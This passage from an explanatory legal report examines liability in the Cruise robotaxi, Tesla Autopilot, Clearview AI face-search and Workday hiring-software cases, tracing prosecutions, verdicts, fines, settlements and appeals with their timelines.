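A single criminal charge followed on 14 November 2024, 409 days after the crash. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California announced in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* that it had charged Cruise with providing a false record to NHTSA with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the agency's investigation. Cruise admitted the charge and signed a deferred prosecution agreement that requires it to pay $500,000, cooperate with investigators, set up a safety compliance programme and report on it every year for three years. If Cruise breaks the agreement, prosecutors can take it to trial on the charge it admitted.

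The crash itself would have made a poor criminal case because a human driver caused the first impact, the woman survived, and nobody at Cruise had chosen to drag her. Cruise's report of the crash was much easier to prosecute because its author had a written duty, a deadline and a form that asked for post-crash details. NHTSA asserted that Cruise already knew about the dragging when it filed the report. Prosecutors could therefore look for evidence of a guilty mind in one day's paperwork instead of years of software development.

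Even so, a jury might have acquitted. On the morning of 3 October, Cruise employees tried to show NHTSA a video that included the dragging, but technical problems stopped that part from playing. They gave the agency a copy the same day. A defence lawyer could have asked why a company trying to deceive NHTSA would hand over the footage. Because of the agreement, prosecutors didn't have to answer that argument at trial. They also gave Cruise credit for publishing an internal investigation, sharing some legally privileged documents, and parting with the employees responsible.

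GM had already signed a deferred prosecution agreement in 2015, over a faulty ignition switch that led to 124 deaths. It forfeited $900 million and accepted an independent monitor. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Attorney of the Southern District of New York Announces Criminal Charges* shows that GM, too, admitted failing to disclose the defect to its regulator and its customers. Prosecutors charged neither the company nor any employee with causing the deaths.

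GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business on 10 December 2024 (day 435), less than a month after the agreement with prosecutors, and moved the remaining work to driver assistance for ordinary cars. GM blamed the cost of expansion and growing competition. The three penalties probably didn't affect the decision, since they came to about $2.1 million and GM had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise. The suspension probably did more damage, because Cruise lost more than a year of driverless service in its main market while Waymo expanded there. The agreement, which was meant to make Cruise report its robotaxi crashes honestly, runs until November 2027 even though GM has stopped funding the robotaxis.

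### Key Largo, 2019

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S on Autopilot along Card Sound Road in Key Largo, Florida. He had pressed the accelerator to reach 62 mph, overriding the 45 mph limit that Autopilot applied on such roads. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet, pushing it into a couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

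Her estate sued Tesla on 22 April 2021, three days before Florida's two-year deadline for wrongful-death claims. Angulo sued in August 2022, and the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, in Miami, joined the cases. In the court's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), Judge Beth Bloom let the defective-design and failure-to-warn claims go to trial. She dismissed the defective-manufacture and negligent-misrepresentation claims, according to the defence law firm WSHB.

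The undisputed facts helped both sides. McGee told the emergency operator that he had not been looking. He accepted that he could have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away and that he had known Autopilot would not stop for stop signs. But the car had detected the stop sign, a pedestrian and the parked Chevrolet, and it did not sound a warning or brake. Tesla instructed drivers in its manual to use automatic steering only on highways and limited-access roads, yet the software allowed it on Card Sound Road. In the three months he had owned the car, McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattention. After a strikeout he often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and turned Autopilot on again. Tesla recorded the misuse but did not significantly restrict his access.

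The plaintiffs argued that a safe design would also have blocked Autopilot outside suitable roads, used a camera to check that the driver was watching the road, and braked automatically for obstacles outside the car's lane. In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) replied that none of these features was standard in 2019 and that no car then on sale could have prevented the crash. The reply is much stronger on braking than on the other two features, because GM had sold a Cadillac since 2017 that allowed hands-free driving only on mapped highways and used a camera to monitor the driver's face.

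Causation was the plaintiffs' weaker point. Their expert Mary Cummings conceded that she could not know whether McGee would have reached for his phone without Autopilot. The plaintiffs' experts also accepted that limiting Autopilot to suitable roads would not have stopped him from accelerating. The plaintiffs argued that the system had made him complacent, and McGee gave this some support by testifying that he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* noted that the case raised an old question in product law about how far a company must go to make its products foolproof. Tesla had done better in earlier trials in which the injured people had been using the car themselves. Benavides and Angulo had never chosen to rely on Autopilot, so Tesla could blame only McGee.

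### Dividing the fault

The jury found Tesla liable on 1 August 2025, day 2,290 (Bloomberg Law, *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2025). It assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla (Marquette University Law School, *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*, 2025). These percentages are shares of blame, not probabilities like the 70% in the invented robot accident. The jurors first decided that a defect in the car or its warnings had more likely than not contributed to the crash, and only then divided the responsibility.

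The jury valued the victims' losses at $129 million, including $70 million for Angulo, whose lawyers had asked for $54 million. Tesla's 33% came to $42.57 million. The remaining $86.43 million was McGee's share, and he had settled with the plaintiffs before the trial. Some states still let a victim collect the whole loss from any one of the wrongdoers, but Florida has largely abolished that rule. Under it, the plaintiffs could have pursued Tesla for much of McGee's share as well.

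The jury then added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing the total to $242.57 million. Courts do not divide punitive damages according to fault, because their purpose is to punish the defendant. Florida allows them only if the plaintiff shows intentional misconduct or gross negligence by clear and convincing evidence, a standard between the ordinary civil one and proof beyond reasonable doubt. In product cases, Florida's Supreme Court has required a disregard for human life "equivalent to manslaughter". The civil jury therefore condemned Tesla's conduct in terms close to those of manslaughter, though no prosecutor had charged the company with that crime.

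The division could be very different in another crash. The NTSB found that the driver of a Tesla that hit a family's home in Texas, killing a 76-year-old woman, had pressed the accelerator to the floor, overriding Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. McGee had pressed his accelerator no more than a fifth of the way, which left Autopilot's steering on.

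### The appeal

Judge Bloom upheld the verdict on 20 February 2026, finding that the trial evidence "more than supported" it (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed to the federal Eleventh Circuit court, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed the case as pending in August. The arguments over damages could change the result almost as much as those over liability.

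| Possible result of the appeal | What Tesla would owe |
|---|---|
| The whole award stands | $242.6 million |
| Punitive damages limited to three times Tesla's share of the loss | $170.3 million |
| Punitive damages limited to the same amount as Tesla's share | $85.1 million |
| No punitive damages | $42.6 million |
| No punitive damages, and total losses reduced to the $69 million Tesla proposes | $22.8 million |
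| Tesla not liable | Nothing |

Florida normally limits punitive damages to three times the compensation. Judge Bloom multiplied the full $129 million, which allows up to $387 million, but Tesla wants the court to multiply only its own $42.57 million share. In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), business groups supporting Tesla object that, under the judge's method, a company 1% responsible for a $1 million loss would owe $10,000 in compensation but could face $3 million in punitive damages. They also cite a 2023 tobacco case in which Florida's Supreme Court measured punitive damages against the defendant's reduced share. That ruling makes a cut in Tesla's total award to $170.3 million look likely if the award otherwise survives.

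Tesla also has a good argument for removing the punitive damages. In *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), a Florida appeals court refused to allow punitive damages in a case about another fatal Autopilot crash, because the system was state of the art, met industry standards and came with repeated warnings. Federal judges applying Florida law must normally follow such a ruling unless they have reason to think the state's Supreme Court would disagree. The plaintiffs' best answer is that McGee's strikeouts showed the warnings were not working on him.

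Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reported that Florida's attorney general has taken Tesla's side, with support from Alabama and Georgia. A bill to limit manufacturers' liability for driver-assistance systems died in a Florida Senate committee in March 2026. Electrek also reported that Judge Bloom sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" violations over crash data. An independent researcher had recovered data that Tesla had told the plaintiffs did not exist. Before the trial, the judge had found no bad faith, and Tesla relied on that ruling when it asked for a new trial.

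Tesla rejected a $60 million settlement offer before the trial, according to Electrek. The refusal looks expensive now, but it would save Tesla money if the appeals court struck out the punitive damages.

### The recall and the name "Autopilot"

American carmakers certify their own vehicles, so NHTSA had to investigate a suspected defect and press for a recall. It opened an investigation in August 2021, after Teslas using Autopilot had repeatedly hit parked emergency vehicles. In December 2023, 28 months later, Tesla recalled about two million cars and sent them a software update with stronger prompts for drivers to pay attention. Tesla disagreed with the agency's analysis but did not contest the recall. In April 2024 NHTSA reported at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers had misused Autopilot in foreseeable ways, and it opened a new inquiry into whether the update was good enough. By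 July 2026 it had also upgraded an investigation of how Tesla's more advanced system, Full Self-Driving, performs in poor visibility. That investigation covered 3.2 million cars, according to Electrek.

In July 2022 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) accused Tesla of misleading buyers with the names Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, and sought to suspend its licences to make and sell cars in the state. The DMV later stopped Cruise in 22 days, but the Tesla case did not reach a hearing until July 2025. An administrative judge then recommended a 30-day suspension. In December 2025 the DMV accepted that Tesla had broken the law but gave it time to change its marketing. Tesla did so, and by February 2026 had avoided a halt to sales.

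The California Department of Motor Vehicles took about three weeks to act against Cruise and nearly three and a half years in Tesla's case because it was using different powers. It could suspend Cruise before a hearing because a driverless car might drag another pedestrian. Tesla's case concerned a misleading name, so the company was entitled to a hearing first. The threat of suspension still worked, since Tesla dropped the marketing before any suspension interrupted its sales.

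Tesla's customers are making similar complaints about its self-driving promises in class actions. Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class* reports that Tesla has asked a federal appeals court to decertify the classes, arguing that nothing shows every member saw the statement at issue on its website. The DMV did not have to show what each buyer had read.

### Days from crash to outcome

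The table leaves out the Tesla recall and the California marketing case, because neither arose from a single crash.

| Crash and route | First binding step | Final outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Tempe: regulator action | Tests suspended, day 8 | Uber announces its exit from Arizona, day 66 |
| Tempe: tort claim | Settlement, by day 11 | The same settlement |
| Tempe: criminal inquiry, Uber | None | No basis for liability, day 351 |
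| Tempe: criminal prosecution, Vasquez | Charge, announced day 912 | Guilty plea and probation, day 1,958 |
| San Francisco: regulator action, state | Permits suspended, day 22 | GM ends the robotaxi business, day 435 |
| San Francisco: regulator action, federal | Recall, about day 36 | Consent order, day 360 |
| San Francisco: tort claim | Settlement, by about day 225 | The same settlement |
| San Francisco: criminal prosecution, Cruise | Deferred prosecution agreement, day 409 | Open until November 2027 |
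| Gardena: criminal prosecution, Aziz Riad | Charge, public by about day 750 | Probation, about day 1,280 |
| Key Largo: tort suit | Judgment for the plaintiffs, about day 2,290 | Open; appeal pending in August 2026 |

The two tort claims that settled were among the quickest cases to finish, and both took less time than any criminal case against a driver. Uber and GM could afford to pay and had good reason to avoid having their engineers testify. Tesla chose to go to trial. The Miami verdict may deter other carmakers, but Benavides's family and Angulo waited more than six years for it and could still lose some or all of the money.

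## Clearview AI: fines across borders and a settlement paid in shares

Uber, Cruise and Tesla all had cars and employees in the places whose authorities pursued them. Clearview AI, a face-search company in New York, has no office in Europe, where regulators have fined it about €100 million. No regulator has announced receiving any of the money. In the United States, Clearview told the people suing it that it could not afford to pay them and offered them a stake in the company instead.

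### A search engine for faces

Clearview's software copies photographs from public web pages, including social media, and turns each face into a facial vector, a set of numbers describing its geometry. A customer uploads a picture of an unknown person, and the software returns similar faces with links to the pages they came from. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, explained in *In re Clearview AI* (2026) that such a search can reveal a person's identity, relationships, politics and religion. The company says its database holds more than 60 billion images.

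Few of the people in Clearview's database lost money, so an ordinary tort suit would have had little to compensate. European law recognises more kinds of harm. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation may not use biometric data to identify people without a specific legal ground, such as explicit consent. Vlačihová points out in *60 miliard tváří* that a photograph becomes biometric data only when software extracts the facial vector. On that view, Clearview wronged everyone whose face it processed, wherever they lived, and each country's regulator could act for its own residents.

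The groups that sued in Illinois included one that supports survivors of sexual violence, who are especially at risk because they may be hiding from someone who could use an old photograph to find them. A search can also pick the wrong person. In November 2022, police in Georgia jailed Randal Quran Reid for nearly a week over thefts in Louisiana after a Clearview search linked him to the suspect. He said he had never been to Louisiana, and he sued the sheriff's office that had used the software.

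The harm did not occur on a single day, so the days below are counted from 18 January 2020, when The New York Times revealed what Clearview was doing.

### Five fines and no payment

Privacy groups complained about Clearview to several European regulators in May 2021. Clearview replied that it had never had a contract with an EU customer (Meyer, 2021), but Sweden's regulator had already found that Swedish police had used the app illegally. Both statements may be true, because Clearview had offered police officers free trials. The regulator fined the police 2.5 million kronor and could expect payment because the force was a Swedish public body, but fining Clearview itself proved much less effective.

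| Regulator | Decision | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 10 February 2022, day 754 | €20 million |
| United Kingdom | Announced 23 May 2022, day 856 | £7.5 million |
| Greece | 13 July 2022, day 907 | €20 million |
| France | 17 October 2022, day 1,003 | €20 million, plus €5.2 million in 2023 for disobeying the order |
| Netherlands | 16 May 2024, day 1,580 | €30.5 million |

The regulators also ordered Clearview to stop processing their residents' data. The Library of Congress' *Netherlands* (2024) lists four such orders from the Dutch authority alone. The Austrian regulator imposed no fine but told the company to erase one complainant's data and appoint a representative in the EU, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Decision by the Austrian SA against Clearview AI* (2023). Regulators struggle to serve documents on a company that has no representative, and Vlačihová notes that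 Greece failed to serve its decision.

The four EU countries' fines total €95.7 million, including the additional French penalty. According to noyb, a Vienna privacy group founded by the lawyer Max Schrems, Clearview ignored the fines and did not challenge them. The company has long maintained that the GDPR does not apply to it. Even if it is wrong, the fines are hard to collect because it has no known assets in any of these countries. American courts have traditionally refused to enforce other countries' penalties, and New York's statute on recognising foreign money judgments excludes fines. The Federal Communications Commission could ask the Justice Department to sue Steve Kramer over the New Hampshire robocalls, but the Dutch authority has no comparable body to ask. Regulators have more leverage over X, the social network involved in the Grok cases, because it runs its European business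 from Dublin.

The orders to delete data have been no easier to enforce. After the French fine, Clearview's chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, said that nobody could tell from a public photograph whether a person was French. This is a fair point about sorting billions of pictures automatically, but it does not explain a refusal to erase a named person's data on request. Clearview has erased data on request for residents of several American states.

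### The fight over jurisdiction in Britain

Britain was the exception, because Clearview appealed there. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, proposed a fine of more than £17 million in 2021 and imposed one of £7.5 million in 2022. Since then, the main question in the case has been whether the ICO had any power over the company.

The GDPR covers a foreign company if its processing relates to monitoring the behaviour of people inside the territory. It does not cover activities outside the scope of EU law, such as a state's own national security work. The UK kept both provisions after Brexit. In October 2023 the First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals against the ICO, ruled for Clearview on the second provision. According to DLA Piper (2025), the tribunal found that Clearview's processing fell outside the law because Clearview served only law enforcement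 and security agencies outside the UK and EU, and their contractors.

The ICO appealed, and on 6 October 2025, day 2,088, three judges of the Upper Tribunal reversed that decision. The official summary of *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025) gives their reasons. The exclusion protects only activities that EU member states have reserved to themselves, so a private company is not exempt merely because its customers are foreign police forces. "Monitoring" includes automatically collecting and sorting data for possible later use, even if no human is watching. A company that does no monitoring itself is still covered if its processing relates to monitoring by its customers.

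That ruling decided only whether the ICO had the power to act against Clearview. The judges sent the case back to the First-tier Tribunal, which has yet to decide whether Clearview broke the law and whether £7.5 million was the right fine. Clearview has since got permission to go to the Court of Appeal, according to a 19 December 2025 update to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025).

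The Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, sets out the argument from the written submissions of Privacy International, a charity supporting the ICO. If the judges find that Clearview itself monitors people in the UK, the appeal fails. Otherwise, they must ask whether its processing relates to monitoring by its customers. Clearview would be beyond the ICO's reach if the processing is unrelated. If it is related, one argument would remain, that services to foreign states are exempt, though Clearview does not claim immunity for its own activities.

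Privacy International's best point is that, if Clearview were right, a government could avoid legal limits on surveillance by handing the work to a private company that the law does not cover. But Clearview told the court that an order to delete data could end its business, according to Burt (2026), in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*. That would be a severe result for one country's regulator to impose on a company whose customers are all elsewhere.

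The Court of Appeal had not published a judgment by early December 2026. Even if the ICO wins, it will still have to defend the fine before the First-tier Tribunal and then find assets in Britain to seize. The ruling may matter more to other foreign companies that collect data about British residents and, unlike Clearview, do business in the UK.

### Fixed damages in Illinois

Clearview could not ignore an Illinois court in the same way, because a judgment from one American state is enforceable in the others. Illinois also had an unusually strong law, the Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA). The legislature passed it in 2008, after the bankruptcy of Pay By Touch, a fingerprint payment company, raised fears that someone would buy its customers' fingerprints. Under BIPA, a company must tell people in writing that it is collecting their biometric data and why, and must get their written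 consent.

Under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), a person can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, or their actual loss if it is larger, plus legal fees. In 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court let a mother sue the theme park company Six Flags for taking her son's thumbprint, though she alleged no further harm. She did not have to prove what the thumbprint was worth. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a BIPA case over face scans.

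Fixed damages can also grow out of proportion to the harm. In 2023 the same court held that every scan was a separate violation, in a case that the burger chain White Castle said could cost it $17 billion. The legislature responded in 2024 by limiting each person to one award for repeated collection by the same method. Even under that limit, if Clearview had the faces of a tenth of Illinois's roughly 12.7 million residents, damages for negligence alone would come to about $1.3 billion, more than five times what the company was worth in 2024.

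The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued under BIPA in an Illinois state court in May 2020. Clearview argued that collecting public photographs was protected speech, but the judge let the case proceed. The parties settled, and the court's order of 11 May 2022, day 844, permanently barred Clearview from giving private parties access to its database unless it complied with BIPA. The order also required an opt-out programme for Illinois residents and barred Clearview from giving Illinois police forces access for five years. Clearview once had private companies as customers, but the Seventh Circuit found that it has served only government agencies and their contractors since the settlement at the latest.

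### Shares in place of cash

People in several states had meanwhile filed class actions seeking damages. A judicial panel moved eleven of these cases to the federal court in Chicago. The first settlement talks failed because Clearview could not make a large payment. The mediator, a retired federal judge, said the company could not pay a judgment "in the tens, never mind the hundreds, of millions". Even if the class had won at trial, it might have had to wait behind other creditors in a bankruptcy.

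So the lawyers negotiated for a share of the company. Under the deal they announced in June 2024, the class would receive the value of a 23% stake if Clearview went public, merged or was sold. A settlement master, a retired magistrate judge appointed to manage the stake, could instead sell it to an investor or, until 30 September 2027, demand 17% of Clearview's revenue since the deal's approval. At a valuation of $225 million, the stake was worth about $51.75 million. The lawyers would receive 39.1% of the award in fees, Biometric Update reported. Each class member in Illinois would get ten shares of the fund, each member in California, New York and Virginia five, and each member elsewhere in the country one.

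Judge Sharon Johnson Coleman approved the settlement on 20 March 2025, day 1,888. Sixteen class members had objected and 1,008 had opted out, which she considered minimal opposition. Bloomberg Law's *States Granted Leave to Oppose Clearview AI Privacy Settlement* (2024) reported that 22 states and the District of Columbia opposed it. Robert Weissman and Rick Claypool, class members who would have received one share each, appealed.

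### What the objectors won and lost

The deal did not stop Clearview from using class members' faces. Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Biometric Deal Faces Renewed Pushback From States* (2025) reports that the states called it inherently unfair for this reason and argued that Clearview should at least let anyone in the country opt out. The Seventh Circuit disagreed. Only Illinois residents could rely on BIPA, and the ACLU had already won them an injunction. Class members in California, New York and Virginia had claims under their own states' laws, which the court called untested because none of those laws specifically targeted biometric data. Everyone else depended on unjust enrichment, the claim that Clearview had profited unfairly at their expense. The law on such claims varies by state, and they usually lead to money rather than an injunction.

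Weissman and Claypool also objected that the deal made victims shareholders in the business that had harmed them, tying their compensation to its growth. This is a real problem. In September 2026, *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition* (Kimery, 2026) described a tool that could extend a face search into automated research on a person's background and associates. If the tool sold well, the class's stake would be worth more. The judges answered that the objectors had identified no statute that Clearview's current practices clearly violated, and that legislatures should decide whether to restrict the business. They also accepted the risk that the stake would become worthless, since the alternative was probably bankruptcy. Bankruptcy might not have ended the searches either, because a buyer could have acquired the database, which was the danger that had prompted BIPA.

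The appeal succeeded on a narrower point. Every class representative who approved the deal lived in one of the four favoured states, so nobody negotiated solely for the people who would get one share. Because the fund was fixed, giving Illinois residents a larger share left less for Texans. The judges accepted that Illinois claims were worth more but could not tell whether ten times more was fair. They also noted as a "red flag" that all eight original representatives had refused to sign the deal and the lead lawyers had replaced them with four others. Some of the original group's lawyers had wanted an injunction without compensation, or to keep suing even if it bankrupted Clearview.

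On 13 July 2026, day 2,368, the appeals court vacated the approval and sent the case back to Judge Coleman. Clearview's lawyers had told the court that the company had been setting revenue aside since March 2025, but without an approved settlement the class has no right to that money. The ruling allows another settlement in shares, provided the one-share group has its own representative and lawyer and the judge examines Clearview's revenue herself.

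### A criminal complaint against the managers

By the time American judges were weighing the share deal, European regulators had begun to consider action against Clearview's managers as well as the company. When the Dutch authority announced its fine in September 2024, its chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, said it would investigate whether it could hold the managers personally liable, PPC Land reported. In the Netherlands, directors can be liable if they know of violations, have the power to stop them and knowingly let them continue.

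On 28 October 2025, day 2,110, noyb asked Austrian prosecutors to pursue a criminal case. The GDPR lets member states add criminal penalties, and section 63 of Austria's data protection act makes it a crime to misuse certain personal data, including data obtained unlawfully, with intent to make an unlawful profit or cause harm. The maximum sentence is one year in prison, just long enough for Austria to issue a European arrest warrant, which police anywhere in the EU can act on. A company with no presence in Europe can ignore a fine indefinitely, but under such a warrant a manager could be arrested when travelling in the EU. Extradition from the United States is much less likely, because American law has no obvious equivalent of the offence.

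Proving intent would be difficult. Prosecutors could show that regulators had told Clearview repeatedly since 2022 that it was breaking the law. A manager could reply that the company sincerely believed European law did not apply to it, and that a British tribunal had agreed in 2023. The Upper Tribunal reversed that decision three weeks before noyb filed its complaint, but the reversal weakens the defence only for conduct after it. Ton-That also stepped down as chief executive in December 2024, so prosecutors would have to establish who was directing the scraping at each point.

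Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025) reported that executives risked jail, but no charge or arrest warrant had become public by early December 2026.

### Days since the exposure

| Route | First binding step | Final outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator action, four EU countries | Italian fine, day 754 | None of the fines known to be paid |
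| Regulator action, UK | Fine announced, day 856 | Open; appeal heard in October 2026 |
| Statutory civil suit, ACLU | Settlement order, day 844 | The same order, day 844 |
| Class actions, United States | None in force; approval of day 1,888 vacated on day 2,368 | Open |
| Criminal prosecution, Austria | None; complaint filed on day 2,110 | Open |

The ACLU finished its case much earlier than the class did, partly because it asked for no damages. Clearview could do without its private customers, and the court that approved the order could punish a breach.

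## Discrimination by hiring and lending software: Workday and the agencies

A rejected job applicant has to show much more than an Illinois resident in Clearview's database, who can claim a fixed sum without showing any loss. The applicant usually doesn't know whether software played any part in the decision. The leading American case of this kind is against Workday, a California company whose software more than 11,500 organisations use. It began in February 2023 and has not reached trial. Since then, the federal government has turned against the legal theory behind the case.

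### A neutral rule with unequal results

The three most relevant federal statutes are Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers race, sex and other traits; the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, which protects people aged 40 and over; and the Americans with Disabilities Act, which covers disability. One way to violate them is to reject someone because of one of these traits, which requires intent. The other is disparate impact, in which a neutral rule burdens a protected group without a good enough reason.

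The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Duke Power, a North Carolina company, required a high-school diploma and passing test scores for its better jobs. These requirements excluded far more Black than white workers, and the company could not show that they predicted job performance. The Court ruled that good intentions did not excuse the result.

Suppose an employer receives 1,000 applications, 600 from people under 40 and 400 from older people. Its software recommends 120 of the younger applicants (20%) and 48 of the older ones (12%), so the older group's selection rate is 60% of the younger group's. Under the four-fifths rule, federal guidelines from 1978 treat anything below 80% as a warning sign. Courts also ask whether chance could explain the gap. Here, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in a thousand. If the software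 had picked 12 of 60 younger applicants and 5 of 40 older ones, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in three. An applicant who sues one small employer may therefore have too little data to prove a disparity, while the company that sells the software to thousands of employers has much more.

As *Help Wanted, Screened by Algorithms* explains, the employer can still defend the practice that produced the gap as job-related and consistent with business necessity. The applicant can then win by identifying another method that would have met the employer's needs without the same effect, and that the employer refused to use. Employers have an easier defence in age cases, where they need only show that they relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

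Software makes intent especially hard to prove. A model trained on a firm's past hires may favour recent graduates or people without career gaps, though nobody at the firm wanted or noticed this. A disparate impact claim lets the applicant rely on the model's results instead of proving intent. However, under Title VII, a worker who proves only disparate impact can win back pay and an injunction but no punitive damages.

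### The vendor as the employer's agent

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression and a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and that every employer turned him down. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. Workers must usually complain to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), a federal agency, before suing over job discrimination. Mobley complained in June 2021, according to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (2025), and sued 20 months later.

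Mobley sued Workday instead of the employers. The statutes bind employers and employment agencies, and Workday said it was neither. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first complaint in January 2024 but let Mobley rewrite it. The EEOC, which was not a party to the case, then supported him in its *Brief of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission as Amicus Curiae* (2024).

On 12 July 2024, Judge Lin (2024) allowed the disparate-impact claims in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* to proceed. She agreed with Workday that it was not an employment agency, because Mobley had not shown that it found workers for employers. But the statutes define an employer to include "any agent" of one, and appeals courts in other regions had held an agent liable when an employer handed it a traditional function such as hiring. She found that Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers handed it such a function when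 they let its software reject some applicants and advance others.

Judge Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical vendor that secretly programs its tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer who knew nothing about it could not be liable for intentional discrimination. If the vendor could not be liable either, nobody would be. Lin held that Congress had closed this gap by including agents in the definition of employer. But she dismissed Mobley's own claims of intentional discrimination because he had not alleged that Workday intended its tools to discriminate.

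The ruling extends liability to the software's developer without excusing the employer. Mobley would otherwise have needed to sue more than 100 employers, each with its own lawyers and its own small set of data. The theory does not cover every software maker. If an employer sorts applicants by age in a spreadsheet and ignores the older ones, the maker of the spreadsheet program is not the employer's agent, because the program only carries out the employer's instruction. ElevenLabs's role in the New Hampshire robocall case was closer to the spreadsheet maker's than to Workday's.

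### More than 15,000 applicants in one case

In May 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let Mobley invite other applicants aged 40 and over nationwide to join the age claim (*Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*, 2025). In a collective action, unlike most class actions, people take part only if they opt in. The order covers applications since 24 September 2020 that Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened without recommending the applicant. The employer must also have received that result, or the software must have rejected the applicant automatically.

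Workday objected that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in that period, and that the notice could reach hundreds of millions of people. Judge Lin answered that the scale of the alleged discrimination was no reason to withhold notice. She thought the question of whether the software disadvantaged older applicants could be answered for the whole group at once. Applicants did not have to be qualified for the job to seek an injunction, because the alleged injury was having to compete on unequal terms, though qualifications could matter for damages.

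This test was easy to pass, because at the first stage a judge looks mainly at whether the allegations are plausible, and the order leads only to a notice inviting people to join. In July 2025 the court added applicants screened with HiredScore, which Workday had acquired, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. On 2 December the court approved the plan for notices. More than 15,000 people joined, a tiny fraction of the number Workday had predicted.

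### The rulings of 2026

Workday next argued that the age statute lets employees, but not job applicants, sue over disparate impact, as the federal appeals courts in Chicago and Atlanta have held. Judge Lin disagreed on 6 March 2026. According to HR Dive (2026), she found the EEOC's longstanding view that the statute covers applicants persuasive, though courts no longer have to defer to it after *Loper Bright*. The agency's old interpretation helped the applicants almost a year after the White House had told agencies to retreat from disparate-impact enforcement. Heather Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, thought the order changed little and guessed that Workday's strategy was to fight everything and delay.

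An order of 29 May probably did the applicants more harm. They had asked for the data from Workday's tests of its software for bias, and Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused. She held that attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had curated it, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. Without some protection, companies might avoid testing for fear of creating evidence against themselves. But if lawyers can make the results confidential by directing the tests, a company that caused a disparity may be able to withhold the best evidence of it.

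On 22 June Judge Lin allowed claims under California's discrimination law, including claims by people who live and apply for jobs elsewhere. Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools at its California headquarters, so the law would be regulating conduct inside the state. She also held that Workday can be liable under that law for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are liable, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. Both rulings help applicants whose home states offer weaker protection.

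Workday asked to appeal the question about applicants and the age statute before trial. The judge refused because an early appeal would not bring the case closer to its end, according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026). If the Ninth Circuit eventually sides with the courts in Chicago and Atlanta, the 15,000 people who joined could still lose their federal age claim after years of litigation. The race, sex and disability claims do not depend on this question.

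### What the applicants still have to prove

On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to certify nationwide classes for claims of discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. They cited a Workday witness who said people submitted more than 356 million applications through its recruiting software in 2024, and employers made more than 27 million job offers, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026).

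These figures imply about one offer for every 13 applications. If every application had that chance, independently of the others, only about one applicant in 2,700 would be rejected 100 times in a row. But for applicants with a 2% chance each time, the share would be about 13%, and people who apply for very many jobs may well have lower chances than average. Mobley's rejections were enough to justify investigating the software, but they cannot prove what it did.

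On 10 November, Workday opposed the classes and asked the judge to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that Workday calls itself a software vendor that "made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday says each customer chooses whether to switch on the disputed features, which two different companies built and trained on different data. It also contends that there is no evidence its AI ever scored the overwhelming majority of those who joined the collective.

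Workday's most damaging argument is that applicants reported the same rejection or silence from employers that had enabled a disputed feature and employers that had not. Of the employers named in the plaintiffs' own declarations, only 112 had enabled one and nearly 500 had not. This suggests that much of the rejection and silence had nothing to do with the AI. But most applications fail at any employer, so the similarity does not clear the software. A proper test would compare the success rates of older and younger applicants at employers with the feature on and off.

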